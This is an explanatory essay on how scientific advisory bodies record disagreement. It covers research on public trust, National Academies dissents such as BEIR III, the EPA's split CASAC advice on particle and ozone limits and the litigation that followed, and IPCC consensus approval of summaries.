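Suppose ten scientists advise a ministry on a pollutant. They might all sign a statement that the safe limit lies between 4 and 8 units, or six might say it is 4 and four say it is 8. The minister learns about the same range either way. But readers can attribute the joint range to the difficulty of the question, whereas if the panel splits, some of its members must be wrong and readers can't tell which.

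Research on science communication suggests that the public responds differently to divided and united experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted earlier experiments by the kind of uncertainty people read about. Disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects, for example on belief in the claim or the scientists' credibility. Numerical ranges and probabilities tended to have positive effects or none.

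The best-known experiments on stated uncertainty are in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read facts about subjects such as global warming and immigration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

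*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment in which even a small sceptical minority of scientists noticeably weakened Americans' support for environmental policy. This is the result that should most worry a panel considering a minority report. However, it concerns dissent across a whole profession, and a panel that publishes two dissents with reasons gives readers more to judge by than a percentage of sceptics does.

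These results also come from different experiments on different topics. A direct test would describe the same panel and the same range of estimates to everyone, and vary only whether the members signed one report together or split. Until someone runs one, the gap between the effects of disagreement and stated uncertainty could partly reflect the topics. Studies of disagreement often deal with politically contested science, where people already have a side to defend.

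Disagreement among scientists can lower support for a policy without lowering trust in the scientists. Someone who learns that a fifth of the experts doubt a danger may sensibly want less spent on it, while trusting all of them as much as before. The same applies to courts. In Condorcet's model, a 5 to 4 majority is less likely to be right than a 9 to 0 one, so a reader can reasonably be less ready to accept its decision without trusting the court less.

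The studies of central bank votes can't settle whether the public trusts a divided panel less, because they measure how traders react. A fall in share prices after a dissent is little evidence of whether someone with a mortgage thinks the bank is competent or honest.

### Acceptance today and trust over years

Political scientists distinguish support for a particular decision from diffuse support, the goodwill toward an institution that makes people put up with decisions they dislike. The experiments on dissent measure support for particular decisions. Salamone and Bentsen both asked about diffuse support, but they asked before describing any ruling, so that they could control for it in the analysis. Their results therefore can't show whether reading about a dissent raises or lowers diffuse support, which is what most people mean by trust in an institution.

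The wording of the questions also matters. American researchers usually ask whether people should accept a ruling as final or try to get it changed. Bentsen thought Norwegians would hardly imagine challenging their Supreme Court, and so asked how acceptable the decision was. Some respondents could have answered by saying how much they liked the decision.

Participants in all of these experiments answered moments after reading a short description of an imaginary ruling. A regular news reader might see a court or panel split dozens of times over ten years. The effects could add up, or people could get used to dissents and stop noticing them. Someone who first learns during a crisis that experts disagree, after years of apparent unanimity, might react worse than a reader in either situation. None of the experiments on courts followed people long enough to test these possibilities.

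Norway's Supreme Court has published dissents for longer than any other European court described here. Its judges resisted publication because they feared it would damage their standing with the public. That damage has had more than 150 years to appear, yet Norwegians trust their legal system highly. This is only one country, and the high trust may explain why Norwegians accept dissents so easily.

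## What happens when a member of a scientific panel rejects its report?

Scientists who advise the United States government through the National Academies can write a dissent, but few do, whereas judges on Norway's Supreme Court can do so as an ordinary part of the job. The Academies are private, non-profit bodies for science, engineering and medicine, the oldest of which was chartered by Congress in 1863. Their National Research Council (NRC) runs most of the studies. According to the National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures*, the Academies produced 200 to 300 reports a year in the mid-2000s.

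### How the Academies make a consensus report

A federal agency usually pays for the study and agrees on a written list of questions with the Academies. The Academies then choose 10 to 20 unpaid experts, who work for between six months and two years. They hear evidence in public but deliberate in private. Their drafts stay confidential even after the report comes out, according to the National Academies, so outsiders can't compare early and late versions the way they can compare Fed transcripts with votes.

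Outside experts, whose names the committee doesn't know, then review the draft. The committee has to answer their comments but doesn't have to agree with them, and one or two monitors decide whether the answers are good enough. Finally, every member and the responsible officials sign off. The agency that paid for the study can't suggest changes. Each published report carries a notice that it "represents the position of the National Academies", so anyone who rejects it is disagreeing with the institution as well as with colleagues.

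### What a member who cannot agree may do

Each member has the right to issue a dissenting opinion, but the Academies' review guidelines call this a "final recourse". Members should first try to describe their disagreement in the report itself. If that fails, a member may write a dissent of up to 5,000 words. The Academies print it as an appendix, and the introduction and table of contents must mention it.

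The dissenter must address only the questions the committee was asked, and may not misrepresent the majority or include other inaccuracies. The chair of the Report Review Committee, which oversees all the Academies' reviews, deals with any doubts about the dissent's contents. Outside reviewers can comment on the dissent, but its author only has to consider their comments, whereas the committee must answer comments on its report in writing.

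These documents mention resignation only for conflicts of interest, when the Academies may ask a member to leave. Members are volunteers and can presumably also resign in protest, but the right to a printed dissent belongs to committee members, so someone who resigned might lose the chance to explain why in print.

The National Academies' current review guidelines don't mention dissent, and they require all authors to approve the revised draft. A page archived in December 2016 listed the right to dissent. The guidelines are a short guide for reviewers, so the omission is weak evidence that the Academies have withdrawn that right.

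### Low doses of radiation, 1980

In 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency asked the Academies to update their estimates of the harm done by low doses of radiation. The National Research Council published the update in 1980 as *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*, known as BEIR III after the committee's initials.

Most of the evidence came from people who had received high doses of radiation, such as atomic bomb survivors. The committee had to use it to estimate the effect of low doses such as 10 rads, roughly what a person gets from natural background radiation in a century. Its members disagreed about the curve that connects high doses to low ones. On a linear curve, risk rises in proportion to the dose. On a quadratic curve, it rises with the square of the dose, so small doses do very little. A linear-quadratic curve adds the two.

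Suppose all three curves give the same risk at 100 rads. The table shows how much of that risk remains at 10 rads. The calculation for the mixed curve sets its two parts equal at 116 rads, a figure the committee used.

| Curve | Risk at 10 rads, as a share of the risk at 100 rads |
|---|---|
| Linear | 10% |
| Linear-quadratic | about 6% |
| Quadratic | 1% |

The Academies released a first version in May 1979, then stopped distributing it because many members thought the cancer section didn't reflect the range of opinion on the committee. A smaller group rewrote the section, preferring the linear-quadratic curve and treating the others as upper and lower limits. The group estimated that a single dose of 10 rads would raise the natural rate of cancer deaths by 0.5% to 1.4%.

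Nineteen of the 21 surviving members endorsed it. The two who didn't were on opposite sides. Edward Radford, an epidemiologist who chaired the committee, thought the linear curve was right for solid tumours, which make up most of the cancers that radiation causes. The majority had based the shape of its curve on leukaemia data, and he considered this arbitrary because leukaemia develops differently. Harald Rossi, a radiation physicist, preferred the quadratic curve. He pointed out that cancer deaths in Nagasaki showed no detectable excess below about 300 rads, and feared that cautious regulators would adopt the highest estimates in the report.

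Rossi and Radford also rejected each other's science. Rossi had helped develop a theory that radiation damages a cell through pairs of smaller injuries, and Radford called the theory "quite unacceptable" as a guide to human cancer.

A third member, Edward Webster, signed the report but attached comments, which two others supported. He showed that the committee had adjusted its preferred curve for solid tumours to fit the leukaemia results, and that without that adjustment the estimates would have been about a third as large. Readers could see that a single disputed step accounted for most of the published estimates.

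The Academies printed all three statements inside the cancer chapter, without review or editing. Radford's filled 28 pages, almost certainly more than the later 5,000-word limit would have allowed. The committee printed no reply, though the rewritten chapter was in effect its answer to Radford. In his covering letter, Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told the EPA to use the linear curve if it wanted to be cautious and the linear-quadratic curve if it wanted the scientists' best judgement. He defended the year's delay as better than giving "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists". By contrast, the abstract of *BEIR-III report and the health effects of low-level radiation* states that the committee "has not highlighted any controversy".

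Later committees moved towards Radford's position. The next full review, in 1990, used a linear curve for solid tumours and a linear-quadratic one for leukaemia, as did another in 2006. Radford had accepted this combination in the 1979 draft. By 1990 scientists had recalculated the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and followed the survivors for longer, so evidence that nobody had in 1980 partly vindicated him. His statement still gave the EPA a fair description of where the field might go.

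### Yucca Mountain, 1995

Congress asked the Academies in 1992 to advise on safety standards for burying nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A standard has to specify whom it protects, since waste may leak into groundwater thousands of years from now and nobody knows who will drink the water.

Most of the committee preferred to estimate where future people were likely to live and draw water, and to calculate the risk from those probabilities. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, wanted to assume a subsistence farmer who lives where the contamination is worst and grows food with the contaminated water. He thought the majority's method lacked a sound scientific basis and could make the site look safer than it was. His objection appeared in an appendix as a "personal supplementary statement". The committee answered him mostly in the report itself, which described each method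 in its own appendix.

The EPA's 2001 rule adopted parts of each. It protects a hypothetical person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, as Pigford's farmer would, but eats like today's residents of the nearby Amargosa Valley.

On another question the majority's view was legally binding, because Congress had required the EPA's standards to be consistent with the Academies' findings. The EPA had limited the main standard to 10,000 years, but the committee had found no scientific basis for that limit, and a federal court struck it down in 2004. When an advisory report binds an agency like this, it is harder for a dissent to influence policy, because the agency can't freely choose to follow it.

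### Cars and safety, 2002

Lighter cars use less fuel but may protect their occupants less well. In its 2002 report on American fuel economy standards, a National Research Council committee estimated that smaller and lighter vehicles, partly a result of the standards, had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993. That was about 3% to 6% of road deaths that year.

David Greene, a transport researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Maryann Keller, a car industry analyst, dissented on this point alone. They argued that the link between fuel economy and safety was too poorly understood to support such a number. If every vehicle became lighter, for example, each would do less damage to the others in a collision, and total deaths might not rise. The report included their dissent as an appendix, and the majority wrote in its finding that "all but two members" supported it. The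 majority relied on statistical work by the government's road safety agency and kept its estimate.

Since the 2011 model year, the agency has based each car's fuel economy target on its footprint, the area between its wheels, so making cars smaller doesn't make the target easier to meet. The agency's 2012 analysis found that reducing weight without changing the footprint clearly raised deaths only for the lightest cars. Greene and Keller were right that the relationship between weight and deaths was more complicated than the majority's estimate implied, though reducing weight can raise deaths, as the majority found.

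In these three reports, the dissenters rejected a specific method or estimate, and readers could compare their version with the majority's. The Academies' rule seems to suit this kind of dispute well.

### How rare are dissents?

The Academies' guidelines say members fail to agree "on rare occasion", and the booklet for new members says most committees end up unanimous, but neither gives a rate. Other dissents include a minority statement in the National Academy of Sciences' *Responsible Science* (1992) by members who thought the report was equivocal in defining misconduct.

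If one report in 100 has a dissent and committees have 15 members who decide independently, each member dissents about once in 1,500 reports. If members dissented as often as Fed voters do, in 6.4% of votes, 63% of reports would have at least one dissent. The comparison is unfair to the Academies, because a Fed member has to vote on one interest rate while an Academies committee can spend months changing its text until everyone can sign. But it gives an idea of how much agreement has to be produced before a report is published.

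### Two agencies that record dissent as routine

European Union law treats minority views as part of the advice. The table compares the Academies with the European Medicines Agency, whose main committee recommends whether to approve a medicine, and the European Food Safety Authority, whose panels assess risks in food.

| | National Academies | European Medicines Agency | European Food Safety Authority |
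|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement needed | Every member signs off, apart from dissenters | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority | A majority of the panel |
| What the losing side provides | An optional essay, as a last resort | A "divergent position" with reasons, signed by named members | A minority opinion, which the panel must record |
| Where readers find it | Appendix to the report | Attached to the committee's opinion | Published with the panel's opinion |

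The medicines committee publishes dissenters' names even though national governments nominate its members for renewable terms, as they do for the Governing Council of the European Central Bank. This shows that named dissent can work with national nominees, although governments probably care less about how their nominee votes on one drug than about interest rates.

The committee must also answer yes or no to each application, so members can't resolve a disagreement by adjusting the wording. The food authority's panels are more like the Academies, since they too write long scientific reports. In 2009, two members of its panel on biological hazards filed minority opinions on whether genes for antibiotic resistance in modified crops could harm health or the environment. The majority thought harm was unlikely.

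The European Commission approved a modified potato containing such a gene the next year. An EU court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had not sent its revised proposal and the new scientific opinion back to the committees of national representatives. The court thought the outcome could have been different if the Commission had done so, partly because the 2009 opinion, with its minority views, expressed more uncertainty than earlier ones. The recorded dissent mattered even though the court did not have to decide whether the dissenters were right.

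*Minority Reports*, Dang's article on dissent in science, discusses the objections that publishing minority views weakens a group's cohesion, gives space to fringe opinions and lets elites capture the process. The EPA has had to work with openly split advice on air pollution.

### Agreement, wording or selection?

Some of the unanimity at the Academies must reflect real agreement, because members spend months reading the same evidence and outside reviewers test their reasoning before anyone signs.

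Careful wording also explains some of it. The booklet warns members against "unanimous conclusions that are so limited" that they add little to anyone's understanding, which suggests that the Academies have seen this happen. Deborah Stone complained of this in her dissent to the Institute of Medicine's *Disability in America* (1991), a report on preventing disability. She called its summary "a bland consensus document" and counted only seven recommendations out of 27 that would directly help people or prevent disability. Most of the rest were uncontroversial requests for more research, training and coordination. She also wrote that a recommendation for universal health insurance disappeared between drafts, and that the report hardly discussed abortion after a representative of the sponsor, the Centers for Disease Control, told the committee, "We don't want a report that is controversial."

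The other 22 members replied in the same appendix that she could not judge the process, because she had attended only two of the six full meetings. She had also announced at the third meeting that she might write a minority report. Their reply weakens her account of the discussions, but anyone can check her count of the recommendations.

BEIR III is the best evidence of how wording can help a committee agree, because the first version of the report became public. In 1980 the committee presented three curves instead of one, so 19 members with differing preferences could all sign. This was honest, since the report showed the disagreement. If the committee had removed the estimates instead, it would have looked just as united, but readers would have learned much less. Because the Academies keep drafts confidential, readers usually can't tell whether a committee has shown its disagreement or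 removed the disputed material.

The effect of selection on dissent is harder to assess. The Academies exclude most people with a financial stake in the outcome and try to balance points of view, adding members if a committee looks lopsided. A balanced committee should disagree more often, which makes the rarity of dissent more surprising. But the consumer group CSPI argues that how the Academies nominate and choose committee members strongly influences the committees' conclusions. Staff draw up the list of candidates and are probably less likely to include someone known for refusing to compromise.

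The Academies also choose which questions to study, and now say they will avoid projects that would require value judgements or for which there is too little evidence. Those are the projects most likely to split a committee. The low-dose radiation study might have been hard to approve under the evidence criterion.

Compromise over wording probably explains the rarity of dissents better than selection does, because the rules push members towards it at every stage. A member with a small reservation can ask for a changed sentence, whereas a dissenter has to write an unpaid essay against colleagues who may print a rebuttal. An anonymous survey of members after each report came out would show how many had signed with serious doubts. It would cost little, and nobody would have to break the confidentiality of the drafts.

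## What did split advice on air pollution do to American air standards?

The National Academies' committees can spend months rewording a report until every member will sign it. When the scientists who advise the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on air pollution can't agree on a safe level, their letter instead gives both the majority's range and the minority's, so readers can follow what later happened to each. But each of the last three administrations has replaced most or all of these advisers, so a change in the advice may be due only to the change in members.

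### Seven advisers and a duty to explain

Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) in 1977. The head of the EPA, called the Administrator, appoints its seven members. They must include at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, one physician and one representative of state air pollution agencies.

Every five years the committee reviews the national limit for each major pollutant and recommends any changes. The EPA Administrator makes the decision, but if a rule differs "in any important respect" from the committee's recommendations, the agency has to publish its reasons, as the D.C. Circuit explains in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The law firm Foley Hoag's blog post *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) repeats its author's earlier claim that agreeing with the committee is "both a necessary and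 sufficient condition" for a rule to survive in court.

The law makes scientific dissent unusually useful to opponents of a strict limit. The Administrator must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that cost may not influence the limit. A company that objects to the expense therefore has to argue that the evidence of harm is weak, and a committee member who agrees helps its case.

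The committee debates its letters in public meetings, and outsiders comment on the drafts. The Academies would keep such drafts confidential. In 2022, members softened a passage on wildfires between the draft and the final letter, according to E&E News' *EPA panel backs tighter soot standards*. The committee also attaches members' individual written comments to its letters.

### The divided committee of 2019

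Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. They come from wildfires, engines, power stations, factories and farms. The EPA limits their average concentration over a year and over 24 hours. It set the annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1997 and lowered it to 12 in 2013, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*.

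For decades, a larger panel of specialists on each pollutant had worked alongside the committee's seven members. Administrator Andrew Wheeler disbanded the particle panel in 2018, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Presents Testimony on the Draft EPA Policy Assessment for Particulate Matter*. The committee's chair, the risk analyst Tony Cox, wrote to Wheeler in April 2019 about the missing expertise. According to the network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026), the committee had found that it did not know enough to advise on whether the limits were adequate.

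The committee still gave its advice. The EPA's career staff had tentatively concluded that the annual limit was too weak to prevent thousands of premature deaths. Most of the committee disagreed, and most of its members were Wheeler's appointees, as Reilly reported for Greenwire. Allen (2022) counts six of the seven members against the staff's conclusions in *Update on Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee PM and Ozone NAAQS Reviews*, a set of slides for state air officials. Allen was not neutral, since he worked for an association of north-eastern air agencies and called the 2019 review "politicized & flawed".

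Members who wanted to keep 12 thought it was still substantially uncertain whether the particles caused the deaths and illnesses associated with them. The other side pointed to recent studies that linked the particles to deaths even in places where the average was already below 12. In some of these studies, the link persisted after the researchers excluded everyone exposed to more than 12. Bachmann (2019), a former EPA official, told the committee that it was "understaffed and divided" and lacked the range of expertise to do the review properly.

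In December 2020 Wheeler kept every particle limit unchanged. He took the average pollution level in each of the main American studies that relied on air monitors, then averaged those figures, which gave 13.5. The existing limit of 12 was lower, so he considered it reasonable. But an average hides the studies done in the cleanest air. If one study finds harm where the air averages 10, a limit of 12 does not protect the people in that study, however many other studies took place in dirtier air.

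The 2019 dissent had no visible effect on this decision. Wheeler followed the majority, and he would probably have kept the limit without its advice. States and health groups sued, but the court had not ruled by June 2026, more than five years later, because the EPA kept asking it to wait. No judge has therefore decided whether the advice of a majority that doubted its own expertise was enough to justify keeping the limit.

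### Two ranges in 2022

President Biden's Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee in 2021. He then brought back two of Wheeler's members, the Georgia air regulator James Boylan and the lung specialist Mark Frampton, but not Cox, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. A specialist panel again assisted the seven-member committee, and EPA staff added studies published since the earlier review.

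In March 2022 all seven members agreed that an annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre did not protect public health. They disagreed about how far to lower it and whether to lower the 24-hour limit. The table gives both sides' recommendations and the limits the EPA adopted two years later, in the same units.

| | Limit in 2022 | Majority | Minority | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual average | 12 | 8–10 | 10–11 | 9 |
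| 24-hour average | 35 | 25–30 | 35 | 35 |

The minority was small. Allen counted "1 or 2 holdouts" just before the letter came out.

The argument over the annual limit was partly about how to compare monitor readings with study results. An area passes or fails on its worst monitor, which usually reads higher than the area's average, while the studies mostly report averages. The lowest average in the key American studies was 9.3. According to the EPA's analysis, a limit 15% to 18% above a study's average would generally keep people's exposure below that average, so an average of 9.3 corresponds to a limit of 10.7 to 11.0. The minority stressed this difference between the worst monitor and the average. It also thought that the effects of other pollutants and unmeasured differences between people made a limit below 10 or 11 hard to justify. The majority gave more weight to the studies that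 found harm at averages below 10, and to the lack of any sign that the particles become harmless below some level.

On the 24-hour limit, the majority cited studies that found harm even when they counted only days below 25. The minority replied that a tighter annual limit would also lower daily peaks in most of the cities the EPA had modelled, so lowering the daily limit would prevent little extra illness.

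Both positions are reasonable readings of the same studies. The Environmental Protection Network (2022), a group of former EPA staff, thought the top of the majority's range, a limit of 10, was too lax because it would leave "little or no margin of safety". Scientific evidence alone can't settle how much margin is adequate, because that is partly a question of values.

### How the EPA and everyone else used the two ranges

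Regan's final rule, in March 2024, sided with the majority on the annual limit and with the minority on the 24-hour limit. The 24-hour limit is the best candidate for a decision influenced by dissent. But EPA staff had leaned towards keeping it at 35 micrograms per cubic metre before the committee finished its advice, so the minority more likely gave the agency respectable support for a choice it already meant to make.

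The minority may also have affected the annual limit. In 2023 the EPA proposed a limit between 9 and 10, which left out 8, the lowest figure in the majority's range, though it invited comments on limits from 8 to 11. Outsiders can't tell whether the minority's doubts made the EPA less willing to propose 8 or the agency had its own reasons for finding 8 too hard to defend.

Campaigners and companies each quoted the part of the advice that suited them. Earthjustice, a law group acting for health and environmental organisations, told the EPA that the committee's majority had found a limit of 8 "scientifically supported", but did not mention that the majority had also found 10 acceptable. Gradient (2023), in comments that the American Petroleum Institute published, repeated the point about monitors and calculated that the lowest study averages corresponded to limits of 10.6 to 11.9, close to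 the minority's range.

When industry groups sued, they asked why the EPA had not chosen 10. This was the most useful argument the split gave them. Only 10 fell within the ranges recommended by both sides, so an Administrator who wanted every adviser's approval would have picked it.

### The case in court

EPA lawyers defended the rule at the court hearing in December 2024, but in November 2025, under President Trump's Administrator, Lee Zeldin, the agency asked the court to cancel it. The agency agreed with the industry groups that the law allowed a revision outside the five-year cycle only after a "thorough review" of the science, and that Regan's EPA hadn't done one. It also said Regan's EPA should have considered costs. Cancelling the rule in court would have spared the EPA from writing a new one and defending it against public comments.

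On 26 June 2026 three judges unanimously upheld the limit of 9, in an opinion by Judge Douglas Ginsburg. Opponents said the EPA had not justified its change of mind since 2020. The court replied that the agency had new studies, had weighed the old ones differently and had the committee's unanimous view that 12 was inadequate. Opponents also said the evidence did not support 9. The court pointed to the range of the committee's recommendations, from 8 to 11, as a sign that the choice required judgement, and said that 9 was not "the only permissible judgment on this record".

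That last remark suggests that a limit of 10 would also have survived, and perhaps 11. In this sense the split gave the EPA more legal room, but probably not much. Judges already give the agency "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific data, and they had several times upheld the method behind the 9, which is to find the lowest average at which a key study shows harm and set the limit slightly below it. The EPA explained that it wanted people living near the worst monitors, not just the average resident, to breathe air cleaner than 9.3. With that explanation, the limit would very likely have survived even if all seven members had recommended 8 to 10.

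It mattered more to the case that nobody on the 2022 committee had defended the old limit of 12. The minority's letter could support an argument for 10 or 11, but not for a return to 12. This may be why the EPA based its request to cancel the rule on its legal powers and on costs.

The EPA rejected the majority's advice on the 24-hour limit and had to explain why. Its legal room to reject that advice is untested because the challengers in this case attacked only the annual limit.

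Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court on 28 August 2026 to review the decision, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026) announced. In their petition, the states ask whether the EPA can revise a limit early without a thorough review, and whether it must ignore costs when it decides to do so. Neither question concerns the split, but the states also argue that the evidence gets less certain as limits fall, which resembles the 2019 majority's view. The limit of 9 remains in force, and another court has ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas meet it.

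### Ozone, 2023

The ozone review shows that a lopsided vote can achieve little. The 2019 committee had endorsed the existing limit of 70 parts per billion, as EPA staff recommended. In June 2023 all but one of Regan's advisers recommended lowering the limit to between 55 and 60. The remaining member agreed with the staff, who still favoured 70.

Two months later the EPA announced that it would start a full new review instead of finishing the current one. The limit stayed at 70, and the new review was still under way in July 2026 under different advisers. The outcome matched the lone dissenter's recommendation, but there is no evidence that the dissent caused it. The delay also spared the administration from having to announce an expensive new limit shortly before an election.

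### New members or new evidence?

If Allen's count is right, support for lowering the annual particle limit rose from one of seven members in 2019 to all seven in 2022. Boylan and Frampton sat on both committees, and their positions help explain the rise. The D.C. Circuit notes that one of them backed a limit of 12 in 2019 but later decided, on newer evidence, that it was inadequate. The other must therefore have been the only dissenter in 2019, and the five members Regan replaced must all have favoured 12.

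Six seats changed sides, five because the member was replaced and one because the member changed their mind. This probably overstates the effect of the replacements, because the new studies might also have persuaded some of the five who left. The only supporter of 12 who stayed and read them did switch.

Vote counts alone would have badly misled a reader. If each member is right 60% of the time, Condorcet's formula gives an 88% chance that the six who wanted to keep the standard at 12 in 2019 were right, and a 94% chance that the seven who wanted to lower it in 2022 were right. Some of that reversal reflects new evidence. But the formula assumes that nobody chose the members for their likely answers, and an Administrator who picks all seven can produce almost any margin.

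Publishing individual members' positions did help here, because it allowed the judges to cite the member who had changed his mind. That was their best sign that the new advice reflected more than a change of personnel.

### The third committee

The EPA dismissed Regan's committee in January 2025, saying it wanted to reverse the committee's "politicization". The seats stayed empty for more than a year. In March 2026, Zeldin appointed seven people, with Cox again as chair (EPA, *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members*, 2026).

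Joselow (2026) reported in the New York Times that former members criticised the choice of Brian Joondeph, an ophthalmologist and political commentator, for the physician's seat. Heart and lung doctors and others who had studied air pollution had held that seat for fifty years. One other member works for a steelmaker and another for a manufacturer of carbon black. Two more come from state agencies, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality and an agency in Indiana. Both states and the Texas commission are challenging the limit of 9 in court. One member from a state in the lawsuit would not be remarkable, since half the states joined it and the law requires a state representative.

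The National Association of Scholars defended the appointments. Its *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* calls Cox and the statistician Stanley Young "eminent figures" and acknowledges that both have ties to the association.

The June ruling may help the new committee's sponsors. Since the EPA can revise a limit early without a thorough review, it could loosen this one the same way, as the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out soon after the decision. The agency would have to explain why it no longer accepted the reasons it gave in 2024, and favourable advice from Cox's committee would make that easier. Foley Hoag warns in its post that courts may stop deferring to the committee if every administration rebuilds it. In June the judges still gave weight to the committee's advice, though they noted that most of its members had changed.

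Some of the dismissed scientists now meet as the Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group, run by two non-profits, according to E&E News' *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*. They intend to do the same job as the official committee. In 2022, members who disagreed with the majority could put their range in the official letter, and the EPA had to address it. If the outside group recommends 8 and Cox's committee recommends 12, the EPA will have to explain its decision only if it departs from the committee's recommendation.

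## Does approval by consensus make climate assessments understate disagreement?

The EPA can overrule its air pollution advisers as long as it explains why, but the governments that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) advises must agree on every sentence of its summaries before publication. Critics say that this hides disagreement and leaves out the worst possibilities. Their two best-known examples are a sea-level estimate from 2007 and a graph from 2014, though governments seem to have been mainly responsible only for what happened with the graph.

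### From outline to approved summary

The members of the IPCC are 195 countries. The scientists who write its reports are volunteers in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to cut emissions. The IPCC's procedures (2013) set out the main steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline of the report.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and each working group's elected officers choose the authors.
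3. Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered the comments.
4. Governments accept the chapters as a whole and approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

The authors remain responsible for the chapters, which must be labelled on the cover as accepted by governments but "not approved in detail". The 2007 physical science report had 152 lead authors and more than 650 expert reviewers, and received over 30,000 written comments, according to slides hosted by UCAR, an American research consortium. Officials from 113 governments approved its summary.

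Approving a summary usually takes a week. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022. The authors sit on a podium and respond to delegates' requests for changes. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they meet the authors in a corner or a corridor. If many object, they go to a separate room with two delegates as chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The session moves on when nobody asks to speak, so silence counts as consensus.

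Delegates generally can't change a statement without the authors' consent, because the panel would face severe criticism if they did. But they can agree among themselves to delete it. Although the authors can block wording that contradicts their chapters, they can prevent a deletion only by threatening to resign. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 reports, recalls that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" and the two sides reached a compromise the next day.

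### Where disagreement is supposed to go

The IPCC has more rules about recording disagreement than most expert bodies, some in its procedures and the rest in its governing principles (2013).

| Who disagrees | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Scientists, in the research the authors assess | Lead authors must record scientifically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus |
| Scientists, after the review rounds | Review editors must see that an annex describes any significant differences that remain |
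| Governments, on the science | The report explains differing views and, on request, records them |
| Governments, on policy or procedure | The record of the session notes the difference |

The IPCC's members are countries, so only a government can formally dissent from one of its reports. A scientist's objection appears in a chapter as one of several views in the published research, and readers don't learn which of the chapter's authors share it. An author who loses the argument has no equivalent of the 5,000-word dissent that the National Academies allowed.

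Governments, too, rarely use their right to file formal minority reports on the summaries, as Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*. According to De Pryck, governments don't like a summary to name them and usually ask for their reservations to be recorded in the minutes, which far fewer people read.

### Rating the evidence and the agreement

The panel mainly shows scientific disagreement through a standard vocabulary. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to rate the evidence for each important finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they can assign a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. If they can estimate a probability, they use another set of words, in which "likely" means at least 66% and "very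 likely" at least 90%.

A minister can use the separate ratings for evidence and agreement to see why a finding is uncertain, which a vote count doesn't show. Robust evidence with low agreement means that there is plenty of research but its findings conflict, so more of the same may not help. Limited evidence with high agreement means that the few existing studies are consistent, though one new study could overturn their findings. But authors often publish only the confidence level. Someone who reads "medium confidence" can't tell whether experts disagree or have little evidence without looking up the explanation that authors must give in the chapter.

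On the IPCC's confidence scale, "agreement" mostly means agreement in the published research. If a chapter's authors split 6 to 4 over how to read that research, the scale does not record the split. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, so that authors don't copy the first speaker. They do not ask authors to publish these estimates.

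The vocabulary also causes problems in practice. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three special reports published since 2018, notes that the IPCC had not updated the guidance since 2010, although critics thought authors applied it inconsistently. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes the 2014 summary on impacts for giving no numbers alongside the probability words, which readers translate into a wide range of percentages.

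### Sea level in 2007

The 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with the end of the twentieth century. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica into the ocean, because the authors thought models couldn't yet represent it. The summary stated this and added that faster ice flow might raise the top of the range by 10 to 20 centimetres, and that the authors could not rule out a larger increase.

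In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and the numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds. They thought that with the basic science established, governments had more need to know about extreme possibilities, which a consensus may leave out or play down. Grist, an environmental news site, reported that they were especially worried about sea level and feedbacks that release more carbon as the planet warms. Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports.

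Suppose a chapter has ten authors. Six think the ice sheets will add little to sea level this century, and four think they could add a metre but can't say how probable that is. All ten can sign a range that covers only what the models can calculate, followed by a sentence saying the sea could rise further. Both statements are true, but a coastal planner who needs one number will take it from the range.

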